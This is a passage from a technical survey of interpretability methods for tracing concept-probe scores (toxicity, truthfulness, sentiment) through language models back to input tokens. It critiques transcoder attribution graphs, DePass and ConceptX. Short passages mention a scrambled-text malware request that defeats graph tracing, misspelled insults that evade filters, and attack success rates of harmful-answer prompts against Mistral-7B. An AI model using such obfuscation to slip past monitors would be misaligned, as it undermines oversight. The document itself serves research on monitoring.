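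The method, VTRACE, first builds a matrix $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ estimates the direct contribution of token $i$ to a later token $j$. It rescales this to $\widehat W$, with a largest entry of 1. The square of the matrix sums the contributions over all two-step paths, the cube over all three-step paths, and so on. With a factor $\gamma$ that weights paths by their length, the total is

$$R = \gamma\widehat W + \gamma^2\widehat W^2 + \gamma^3\widehat W^3 + \dots = (I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I.$$

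The sum is finite because tokens only contribute to later tokens. To see why the sum helps, set $\gamma$ to 1 and suppose that a patch contributes 0.2 to each of ten generated words, and each word contributes 0.2 to the answer. Each path contributes only 0.04, less than another patch's direct contribution of 0.1, but the ten paths together contribute 0.4.

The indirect paths mattered most when VTRACE ranked image and text tokens together. The researchers restored tokens in order of rank and scored how quickly the original response became likely again. Leaving out the indirect paths lowered the score from 0.610 to 0.470.

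VTRACE produces a ranking, not shares of a total. It sets negative contributions to zero, so it can't show evidence against a response. It also averages $W$ over layers, which allows paths such as one that enters a token at layer 20 and leaves it at layer 3. Such a path is possible for a generated word, which the model processes again from the bottom layer, but not for a token in the prompt.

*DeltaTrace* traces the whole response at once instead of one generated word at a time. It holds the response fixed and runs the model twice, once with the prompt tokens under study and once with them masked. One backward pass then divides the change in the response's log probability among the tokens under study. Where an attention weight and a value both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. In the running example, with both tokens blank in the second run, the first token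 gets 2.875 and the second gets 0.375, the same as averaging over the two blanking orders. In deletion tests on Qwen3-8B, *DeltaTrace* did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, all except the three that asked the model to look up several different keys in a long text.

This approach would need a change to work with a concept score. The log probability of the whole response includes the probability of "abusive", so the insult gets credit for making that word likely. A toxicity score at a later position doesn't include that probability. Because the response is held fixed, "abusive" remains when the software masks the insult, and whatever the word adds to the score in both runs cancels out of the difference. The insult would get no credit for causing the model to write "abusive", so that influence would still need a separate trace.

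## Tracing a probe through sparse features

One way to trace a score through an MLP is to replace the MLP with a network that closely approximates it using parts people can interpret. The trace from the score to the tokens then runs through these parts, which a researcher can label, for example as "slurs" or "film reviews".

### Transcoders

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input. The transcoder's hidden layer is much wider than the MLP's, and only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time. A transcoder approximates the computation that turns one activation into another, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single activation.

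Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d$, the direction it writes. If feature $s$ in an early layer has activation $a_s$, it contributes

$$a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

directly to the input of a later feature $t$ at the same position. Only $a_s$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed connection between the two features, which a researcher can study without running the model.

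Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

$x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat y^{\ell}$ plus a penalty for active features. If several layers of the model just strengthen the same signal, a CLT can represent it with one feature, whereas single-layer transcoders would need one per layer.

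The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next word stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model. Training also takes a lot of compute. They estimate 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9B version.

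### Building an attribution graph

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the imitation by adding a constant at every layer and position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations as the original, and the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.

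The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes (the constants just described) and outputs. An edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. Let $J$ be the matrix that carries a change in the residual stream from the source's layer and position to the target's, through residual connections and frozen attention only. For a single-layer transcoder,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,d_s^{\top}J\,e_t.$$

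With a CLT, the edge is the sum of these terms over every layer the feature writes to. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces $a_sd_s$.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to compute the edges. The software runs a backward pass from the target's input, with the frozen parts held constant, and multiplies the gradient by each earlier node's output vector. One pass gives all the edges into one target, so a full graph takes one pass per active feature.

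The trace of a concept score starts from the concept direction $v$ instead of an encoder vector or a word's output vector. The edges into the probe add up to $S$, apart from any bias terms. An active feature's activation is also the sum of its incoming edges, so we can divide its contribution among its own inputs in the same way, and repeat this back to the input tokens.

Suppose a toxicity score of 5 consists of 4 from a slur feature, 0.5 directly from the insult's embedding and 0.5 from an error node. The slur feature's activation of 2 comes from the insult (1.6), the word "harassment" (0.2) and another error node (0.2). Dividing the feature's 4 in those proportions and adding the other two contributions gives 3.7 for the insult, 0.4 for "harassment" and 0.9 for the errors.

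The running example has no MLP, so its graph has no feature or error nodes. Two edges connect the tokens directly to the probe, with weights of 3.00 and 0.25, the same shares as under CP-LRP.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths with the same matrix series that VTRACE uses. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Pruning the whole graph at once avoids the losses that compound when cutting at every layer. However, the influence scores ignore signs, so they can't show whether a node raised or lowered the output.

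### A probe at the root

Nanda and Jack Lindsey's list of open questions in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, includes graphs that explain a linear probe's readout. Palit and colleagues addressed this question in August 2026 with a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They used publicly available CLTs from *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open software library that accepts any direction as a target. They pruned the graphs in the same way as graphs for an output, except that they kept 95% of the edge influence instead of 98%.

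They studied four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each probe direction is the difference between the average last-token activations of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, with a fifth of the examples held back for validation. The last two columns give the layer they traced from and the probe's validation accuracy at that layer.

| Concept | Positive and negative examples | Gemma | Llama |
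|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and detoxified versions | 22, 90.0% | 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 21, 80.1% | 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Multi-step and single-step questions | 15, 87.6% | 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | 14, 88.2% | 1, 55.2% |

The accuracies are for a slightly different direction from the one in the graphs. Palit and colleagues adjusted the mean difference for the spread of the data before measuring accuracy, but traced the unadjusted version.

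They chose the layer where the positive examples' average score rises most steeply from one layer to the next, and called it the "belief point". They reason that a probe can be accurate at a layer that only carries information forward, while a steep rise shows where the model is building the concept.

That interpretation is doubtful. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in many models the residual stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer, so a raw score can rise steeply in a late layer just because the vector is getting longer. Toxicity was already detectable in Gemma's early layers, although the belief point for toxicity is layer 22 of 26. Layer 22 is a reasonable place to trace from, since tracing back from there covers most of the model's processing, but it needn't be where the model detects toxicity.

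### What the ablations separate

Palit and colleagues ran the ablations described earlier for toxicity and truthfulness on all four concepts, using 50 prompts per concept. They disabled the features found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the graph for the next word's logit, and those found in both. The table gives the average score in Gemma after each removal and, in brackets, the percentage of cases in which the next token changed.

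| Concept | Original score | Probe-only removed | Logit-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The two middle columns differ sharply, most clearly for toxicity and sentiment. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to detect a concept and to choose its next word.

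The last column weakens that conclusion. For toxicity, removing about 166 shared features lowered the score by 66.0, slightly more than removing about 190 probe-only features did. So the toxicity score depends at least as much on features that also influence the next word as on probe-only features. For truthfulness, removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the score, while removing the probe-only ones eliminated 29%.

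Part of the contrast also follows from how the groups were chosen. Features in the logit-only group are there because they had little influence on the probe, so removing them should barely change the score. Features in layers above the probe can't change the score at all. The probe-only result is more informative, since those features could have affected the next word and mostly didn't. A comparison with the same number of random active features would have helped, but the paper doesn't include one.

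The negative scores for reasoning are hard to interpret. Palit and colleagues think the probe was detecting a lack of reasoning in these prompts. But a raw score has no natural zero, so −21.4 may reflect only where the whole data set lies along this direction.

In Llama, removing logit-only features changed the next token every time and moved the scores by less than 0.03, while removing probe-only features never changed the token. Removing probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10, but removing the shared features raised it to 0.67. For sentiment, removing probe-only features raised the score from −0.47 to 2.40, which is far above zero, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a rise towards zero. Disabling about 168 features at once may have pushed the activations well outside their normal range, which could have affected the Gemma results too.

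Llama's truthfulness score stayed at 0.11. The probe was at layer 1, was 55.2% accurate when guessing would give 50%, and had only about 11 features that were unique to it. There was almost nothing to trace, so we can infer little from this result about how Llama represents truth at other layers.

### Predicting accuracy from the shape of a graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a probe's graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They took 35 measurements of each graph, such as the density of its edges and how much a few nodes dominate, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. From these averages, a model made of many small decision trees predicted the probe's accuracy. On held-out combinations of concept and layer in Gemma, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline given only the layer.

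Four concepts and about 25 layers give roughly 100 data points, which are far from independent. From the early middle layers onwards, graphs for neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features. When the test set contained toxicity at layer 15, the training set probably contained toxicity at layer 14 or 16, with nearly the same graph and accuracy. The model could therefore do well by interpolating between neighbouring layers.

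Holding out a whole concept is a better test. The correlations were still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but they ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 across concepts in Llama. Llama's overall correlation was 0.81. When the researchers removed the differences in average accuracy between concepts, it fell to 0.34, and the confidence interval included zero. Some patterns also reversed between the two models. For the reasoning probe, denser graphs were associated with higher accuracy in Gemma and lower accuracy in Llama.

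Graph shape is somewhat informative about probe accuracy in Gemma, but the result doesn't yet generalise to a second model. Palit and colleagues suggest using graph shape as an indicator that needs no probe or labels, but each of these graphs starts from a probe direction they obtained from labelled examples. Anyone with such examples can measure the probe's accuracy directly.

### Surface cues behind the probes

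To learn what each concept's probe responds to, Palit and colleagues recorded which features appeared in each prompt's graph and used their presence to predict how confidently the probe classified the prompt. This worked best for toxicity, with a rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.86 depending on the layer.

Two features in the first layer contributed most to the predicted score. One responds to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Each appeared in roughly half of the prompts and shifted the score by more than 17 points. Palit and colleagues had trained the probe on pairs of sentences with the same topic so that it couldn't rely on topical keywords. But the toxic wording differs within each pair, and the probe seems to have learned to detect that wording. A first-layer feature contains little information about context, so it would probably respond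 to an insult whether the writer was using it or quoting it, as in the harassment report.

In the graphs for the "reasoning" probe, one feature appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and no single-step prompts. It fires on wording that offers a choice between two things, such as "formal or casual" or "fiction from nonfiction". The two sets of questions came from different sources, and this feature distinguishes them by phrasing, without any multi-step inference. However, the features present in a graph explained at most 14% of the variation in the reasoning score, so this wording is only a small part of what the probe measures.

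For truthfulness, the strongest features included one for the names of cities and countries. Palit and colleagues call it a falsehood detector, because many of the false statements in their data put a city in the wrong place. But "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and "The capital of Japan is Osaka" both contain a city name, so a feature for city names alone can't tell them apart. The main sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, which suggests it detects film reviews rather than opinions.

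Feature labels need checking too. The film-review feature is also labeled as a detector of swear words and slurs in the toxicity graphs, so at least one of the two labels is too narrow. The paper also describes one truthfulness feature as detecting true newswire claims in one place and city names in another. And it identifies the feature that fires on comparison questions as two different features, one in layer 11 and one in layer 0.

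### Do the features belong to the model?

The toxicity features may appear in the first layer partly because of how cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) work. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the problem on a small hand-built network that computes a logical formula in two steps. A CLT reproduced the network's output perfectly, but computed it directly from the inputs, without the intermediate step.

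Training encourages such shortcuts because activating another feature in a later layer incurs the full sparsity penalty, while having an already active early feature write to more layers adds very little to it. A LessWrong post on the same work shows the effect in Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski, the lead developers of *circuit-tracer*. Nearly all the contributions to the predicted word came from features in the first two layers. With single-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily through the model.

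Slurs are recognisable from the word itself, so first-layer features for them are plausible anyway. But a CLT could also hide later steps, such as one that distinguishes quoted abuse from the writer's own. Repeating the traces with single-layer transcoders would be a fairly easy check, since *circuit-tracer* includes them for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Another concern is whether the features correspond to anything in the original MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many features have encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match those of a single neuron. These neuron features accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers, but almost none in the first layers of Gemma 3 4B. The remaining features varied between training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second transcoder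 trained from a different random start, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Retraining the CLT could therefore produce a quite different first-layer feature for slurs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest building graphs from the neurons themselves. They demonstrated this by applying a distress steering vector to Gemma 3 27B and using relevance patching to find the neurons the vector acted through, some of which were related to apology. But neurons are worse than transcoder features at picking out specific phrases. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. A toxicity trace may need that precision, since many insults consist of two words that are harmless on their own.

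### How far the graphs reach towards the tokens

Attribution graphs include the token embeddings, so a trace through one can in principle reach the input tokens. Ameisen and colleagues show this for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The graph has separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features that promote that word's initial letter.

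Palit and colleagues counted the embedding nodes in their graphs, but didn't report how much each token contributed to a score or test what happens when a token is removed. The harassment report in their introduction is only an illustration, and they give no trace for it. If a feature is labeled as firing on slurs, the label strongly suggests which word is responsible, but doesn't show how much that word contributed. Dividing each feature's contribution among its inputs, as in the example with a score of 5, would provide that measurement.

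Those shares would still leave out a token's effect on where the model attends. In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by directing attention. When a model completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph leads back to an earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. Likewise, if an opening quotation mark directed attention to an insult, its share wouldn't include that effect. Nanda and Lindsey mention an extension that covers attention, but Palit and colleagues didn't use it.

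Error nodes have no inputs, so any part of the score that reaches one can't be traced further. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence in Ameisen and colleagues' CLT graph came from the tokens and the rest from errors. With single-layer transcoders, 37% came from the tokens. In another part of the 2025 review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that errors are often "too prevalent" to trace the important circuits. Palit and colleagues don't say how much of their probe scores came from errors.

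Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. A toxicity trace would probably have the same problem with insults misspelled to get past a filter.

The graphs also contain only active features. If an apology keeps a toxicity feature below its threshold, that feature is missing from the graph, and so is the apology's effect on it. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing pairs of prompts in which the feature was active in only one. Explaining a low toxicity score this way would mean tracing the text with and without the apology.

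## Building up from the inputs, and where to start

LRP, attribution patching and sparse-feature graphs all start from the concept score and work back to the input tokens. A calculation can also start from the tokens. It splits every internal vector into one part per token, carries these parts up through the layers, and then measures how far each part points along the concept direction.

Write $x_{i\leftarrow m}$ for the part of the residual stream at position $i$ that comes from token $m$. The parts add up to the whole vector, so the score at position $t$ splits without any further rule:

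$$S=v\cdot x_t=\sum_m v\cdot x_{t\leftarrow m}.$$

At the bottom of the network, position $i$ holds the embedding of its own token, so $x_{i\leftarrow i}$ is that embedding and every other part is zero. It is harder to carry the parts through attention, normalisation and MLPs so that they still sum to the activation at each position.

### From fractions to vectors

Early methods kept one number per pair of tokens at each layer, the fraction of one position that came from another, and multiplied these fractions across layers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses such fractions in a method called ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit first divides a word's logit among the positions that each attention layer read from. Those positions already mix several tokens, so it then multiplies each position's contribution by the fractions to divide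 it among the input tokens. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6.

The fractions describe whole vectors, so they are the same whatever the target is. If half of a position's vector comes from "upon" but all of its toxicity comes from an insult, ALTI-Logit still attributes half of the toxicity to "upon". It also doesn't trace the MLPs' outputs back to the tokens. Even so, it did better than gradients and word removal at finding the words that determine grammatical agreement. Arras and colleagues later found that the benchmark sometimes had the wrong noun labeled as the subject. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means the subject always ranks first.

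*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) kept the vectors instead of reducing them to fractions, and carried them through the MLPs as well. At an activation function $g$ with input $z$, it multiplies each part of $z$ by the gain $g(z)/z$, so the parts add up to the function's actual output. On a BERT model that classified film reviews, masking the words that DecompX ranked highest cut accuracy to 40.8%, averaged over different amounts of masking, compared with 64.5% for integrated gradients. The tests covered only classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, both small by current standards.

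### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to generative models in the Llama and Qwen families, and to concept directions. It takes the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations from an ordinary forward pass, then carries the parts through the same layers with these numbers fixed.

Normalisation is simple in these models, because it divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. DePass divides every part at a position by the same number. In attention, each part moves with the weight that the model gave to the whole vector. If $\sigma_j$ is the scale at position $j$, and the value matrices include normalisation's learned factors, the parts after attention are

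$$u_{i\leftarrow m}=x_{i\leftarrow m}+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^h_{ij}\,\frac{x_{j\leftarrow m}}{\sigma_j}\,W_V^hW_O^h.$$

The MLP rule is the unusual one. Suppose neuron $k$ reads along the vector $r_k$, has activation $g_{ik}$ at position $i$, and writes along $w_k$. DePass measures how strongly each part pushes the neuron and puts these pushes through a softmax:

$$\pi_{imk}=\frac{\exp(r_k\cdot u_{i\leftarrow m})}{\sum_{m'}\exp(r_k\cdot u_{i\leftarrow m'})}.$$

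Token $m$ then gets the fraction $\pi_{imk}$ of the neuron's output, $g_{ik}w_k$. The fractions add up to 1, so the parts still add up to the residual stream.

Oddly, this rule can give a positive share to an input that lowered the neuron's activation. Suppose an insult pushes a neuron up by 3, an apology pushes it down by 1, and the neuron's activation is 2. Splitting the activation in proportion to the pushes gives the insult 3 and the apology −1. The softmax gives them about 1.96 and 0.04.

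Tokens that don't push the neuron get a share too, because $e^0=1$. In a 100-token prompt where only the insult pushes the neuron, a push of 2 would give the insult 7% of the output and the other 99 tokens 93% between them. A push of 8 would give the insult 97%. Unless the software excludes later tokens, the formula also gives them a share at earlier positions, which they can't have influenced.

Yet the softmax did better than the proportional rule when Hong and colleagues compared them on factual questions with Llama-2-7b. Removing the top-ranked 10% of tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with the softmax and by 59.4% with the proportional rule. The softmax also did better when they masked everything and restored the top-ranked tokens, possibly because proportional shares become huge when large pushes nearly cancel, whereas a softmax fraction never exceeds 1. They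 compared rankings for an output word, so the results don't show that the softmax gives shares of the right size. The loss of negative shares could also matter more for a concept score.

### Tests with a truthfulness probe

In the experiment most relevant to concept tracing, Hong and colleagues looked for the words that make a model's internal state look untruthful. They gave models a question and a false statement, such as that a Korean speaker's mother tongue is French. They trained a logistic probe at each layer to distinguish truthful from untruthful prompts, and averaged the probes from layer 10 upwards.

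An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens at positions that the probes classify as untruthful. DePass traces the scores at those positions back to the input tokens and masks the same number of tokens, choosing the ones that contributed most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | No statement | False statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
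|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-2-7b, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CounterFact | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama-2-7b, TruthfulQA | 66.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass masking did better than TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations, and TACS did better on TruthfulQA with both Qwen models. The large gains on CounterFact would make sense if a probe often responds at one position to information that came from another, because masking the position where the probe responds would then leave the source in place.

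Simply deleting the false statement would give the accuracy in the "No statement" column, so the test mostly measures whether a method can find that statement. Masking the same number of random tokens would have been a useful comparison, but the table doesn't include it. Hong and colleagues also measured the model's answers after masking, not the probe's score. The experiment therefore supports the words DePass selected but doesn't check how much each word contributed to the score.

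Individual traces show how far back in a text the evidence for a concept can be. In a text about climate change and urban planning, a sparse feature for climate change had an activation of 7.5 at the word "environmental". DePass attributed 9.4 to the much earlier word "climate" and −0.7 to "environmental" itself. In "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of France", "capital" contributed about four times as much untruthfulness to the truthfulness probes' score as "Berlin" did. This result is harder to judge because the falsehood comes from how the words combine.

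### The same answer from either end

Carrying parts upwards and passing relevance downwards give identical shares if both calculations freeze the same things in the same way.

Freezing the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation gains at their values on the prompt makes each layer linear, because every operation in it becomes a multiplication by fixed numbers or an addition. Let $X$ be the residual streams of all positions, stacked into one long vector. Leaving biases aside, layer $k$ multiplies $X$ by a fixed matrix $W_k$, which includes the movement of information between positions.

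Let $x_i$ be the long vector with token $i$'s embedding at its own position and zeros elsewhere, so the input is the sum of all the $x_i$. Let $v$ hold the concept direction at the probe's position and zeros elsewhere. With $L$ layers below the probe,

$$S=v\cdot\Big(W_L\cdots W_1\sum_i x_i\Big)=\sum_i v\cdot(W_L\cdots W_1x_i).$$

Each term in the last sum is one token's share. An upward method starts with $x_i$, multiplies by $W_1$, then by $W_2$, and takes the dot product with $v$ at the end. A downward method starts with $v$, multiplies by $W_L$, then by the matrix below it, and takes the dot product with $x_i$ at the end. Matrix multiplication is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't matter:

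$$v^{\top}\big(W_L\cdots(W_1x_i)\big)=\big((v^{\top}W_L)\cdots W_1\big)x_i.$$

That completes the proof. A bias $b_k$ adds one more term, $v\cdot(W_L\cdots W_{k+1}b_k)$, which also has the same value whether it is computed forward or backward and doesn't come from any token.

In the running example, the upward calculation multiplies the first token's value vector by its attention weight of 0.75. The value vector has a component of 4 along $v$, so the token's share is 3. For the second token, the same steps give 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The downward calculation first multiplies $v$ by 0.75 and 0.25, then carries the results through the value matrix to the two embeddings. It does the same multiplications in a different order, so it also gives 3 and 0.25.

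The downward version is constant-attention LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$. DecompX without its treatment of biases is the upward version, since its activation gain is the identity rule in another form. Researchers developed the two as separate families of methods, but in this case both compute the same thing.

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) confirmed the linearity in real models by freezing the nonlinear terms of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and others, then calculating one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. The matrices hold only for a single prompt, because changing one word changes the frozen values. Each token's share of the final vector therefore may not predict what happens when that token is removed, even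 though the reconstruction is almost exact.

There is also more than one way to freeze a model, and the choice can change how much credit each word gets. Suppose a gated MLP multiplies a gate of 2, which comes entirely from one word, by a value of 3, which comes entirely from another. Golden freezes the gate, which would give all 6 points to the second word. Freezing the value instead would give them all to the first, and LRP's half-and-half rule would give each word 3. Each version is linear and its contributions add up to 6, so each gives the same answer whether you work forward from the inputs or backward from the concept.

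The proof also covers AttnLRP, although AttnLRP doesn't treat attention weights as constants. Its rules still multiply by coefficients that depend only on the prompt, so an upward version would also give the tokens in the running example scores of 1.81 and 0.125 when the query is fixed.

It doesn't cover DePass with the softmax rule, because a token's fraction then depends on how the software has divided the vector. In Hong and colleagues' example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the three tokens of the surname got 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, for a total of 6.05. When they treated the surname as a single part from the start, it got 4.12. Under a linear rule the two totals would be equal. DecompX's treatment of biases breaks linearity in a similar way, because it splits each bias according to the absolute size of its overlap with each part.

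### What each direction is good for

With linear rules, the choice of direction affects only the amount of computation. One downward pass gives every token's share of one score. A second concept, or the same concept at another position, needs another pass.

An upward pass doesn't need a target, so once the parts reach a layer, a researcher can take their dot products with a thousand concept directions at every position for very little extra work. But the pass requires a vector for every pair of tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt and a residual stream with 4,096 entries, that is about 4 billion numbers at each layer. Nearly half are zero, because a token can't influence earlier positions. When the parts don't fit in memory, Hong and colleagues process them in groups, which takes longer.

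The downward pass is the obvious choice for a monitor that raises an alarm about one toxicity score. The upward pass suits an audit of many concepts on a few short prompts, or a case where nobody knows yet which concept to look for.

Building up from the inputs still doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. DePass, like constant-attention LRP, only shows what content moved from one position to another. Hong and colleagues point out that an attention logit is the product of a query and a key, so splitting both into parts would produce a term for every pair of parts.

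### Replacing words without looking inside

A more direct way to work from the inputs is to change them and see how the output changes. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) does this with ConceptX, which needs no access to a model's activations. Its "concepts" are content words in the prompt, such as nouns and verbs. The similarity between the model's answer and a chosen aspect, such as "harmful", corresponds to a concept score.

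ConceptX keeps random subsets of the content words in a prompt and either deletes the rest or replaces them with antonyms or neutral words suggested by GPT-4o mini. The model answers each altered prompt, and a separate embedding model turns the answer and the aspect into vectors. A word's importance is the average cosine similarity between these vectors when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. For example, if the answers' average similarity to the aspect "woman" is 0.30 with a word in the prompt and 0.18 without it, the word's importance is 0.12.

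Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." ConceptX methods ranked the gender word first or second in over half of them, compared with under 10% for TokenSHAP, which scores every token. Part of that gap arises because ConceptX ranks only the content words. In a 20-token instruction with six content words, randomly ranking the content words would put the gender word in the top two a third of the time, compared with a tenth of the time if all tokens were ranked. It is fairer to compare ConceptX methods with each other. Using "woman" or "man" as the aspect put the gender word first nearly twice as often as using the original answer as the target.

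Choosing an aspect helped less when the goal was to change the answer. Amara and colleagues took prompts designed to make Mistral-7B produce harmful answers, deleted the top-ranked word from each, and measured how often the prompts still worked.

| How they chose the word to delete | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 46.3% |
| Random word | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 31.2% |
| ConceptX, aspect "harmful" | 31.5% |
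| ConceptX, original answer as target | 24.2% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 23.3% |

Asking another model for the responsible word worked slightly better than the best version of ConceptX, and much better in a similar test on the sentiment of film reviews. But ConceptX also measures each word's effect, which is the main thing it adds.

ConceptX also skips function words, so it can miss a "not" that reverses a sentence. Amara and colleagues suspect this is why TokenSHAP beat it on sentiment with a Gemma model. For concept tracing, the larger limitation is that ConceptX measures changes in the model's answer rather than in the concept inside the model. In the harassment example, where the model continues with "removed", replacing the insult might barely change the answer even if it erased most of the internal toxicity score.

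### Concepts first or parts first

A separate argument is about what researchers should study first. The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" are easy to confuse with the direction of a calculation, and papers use them inconsistently. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) calls circuit research bottom-up and research on representations of high-level concepts top-down. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides circuit research itself into top-down work, which starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm, and bottom-up work, which starts with data. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls all mechanistic methods top-down. Asking whether research should start with concepts or with parts is clearer.

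In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for studying concepts rather than mechanisms. They compare this to the choice in neuroscience between explaining thought by connections among neurons and explaining it by patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. In their view, a complex system has properties its parts lack, so reducing everything to mechanisms can hide what a researcher wants to understand. People don't study psychology through neurotransmitters or a program through its assembly code, even if they could in principle.

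Their method asks a model to consider the amount of some concept in a series of texts, records the activations, and finds the main direction along which they vary. They used such directions to read honesty, morality and power-seeking, and raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over ordinary prompting. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes much the same approach, which uses pairs of contrasting inputs and studies whole populations of neurons. Palit and colleagues' toxicity experiments give a more specific reason to start with concepts. If a model can represent toxicity without expressing it, research that starts from the output may never find it.

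The case for studying a network through its parts goes back to the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and co-authors set out in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme as treating a network as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. The survey still lists an "ambitious" branch, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, alongside a "pragmatic" one built around safety interventions.

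The argument for this approach is that researchers build probes only for concepts they think to look for. Someone with probes for toxicity and truthfulness learns nothing from them about a third concept that no one labeled, and that concept may be the dangerous one. A probe can also detect something other than its intended concept, as Palit and colleagues' probes did when they relied on surface cues. Zou and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they used only a few example texts. Some runs did noticeably worse because the main direction had picked up superficial features of the texts.

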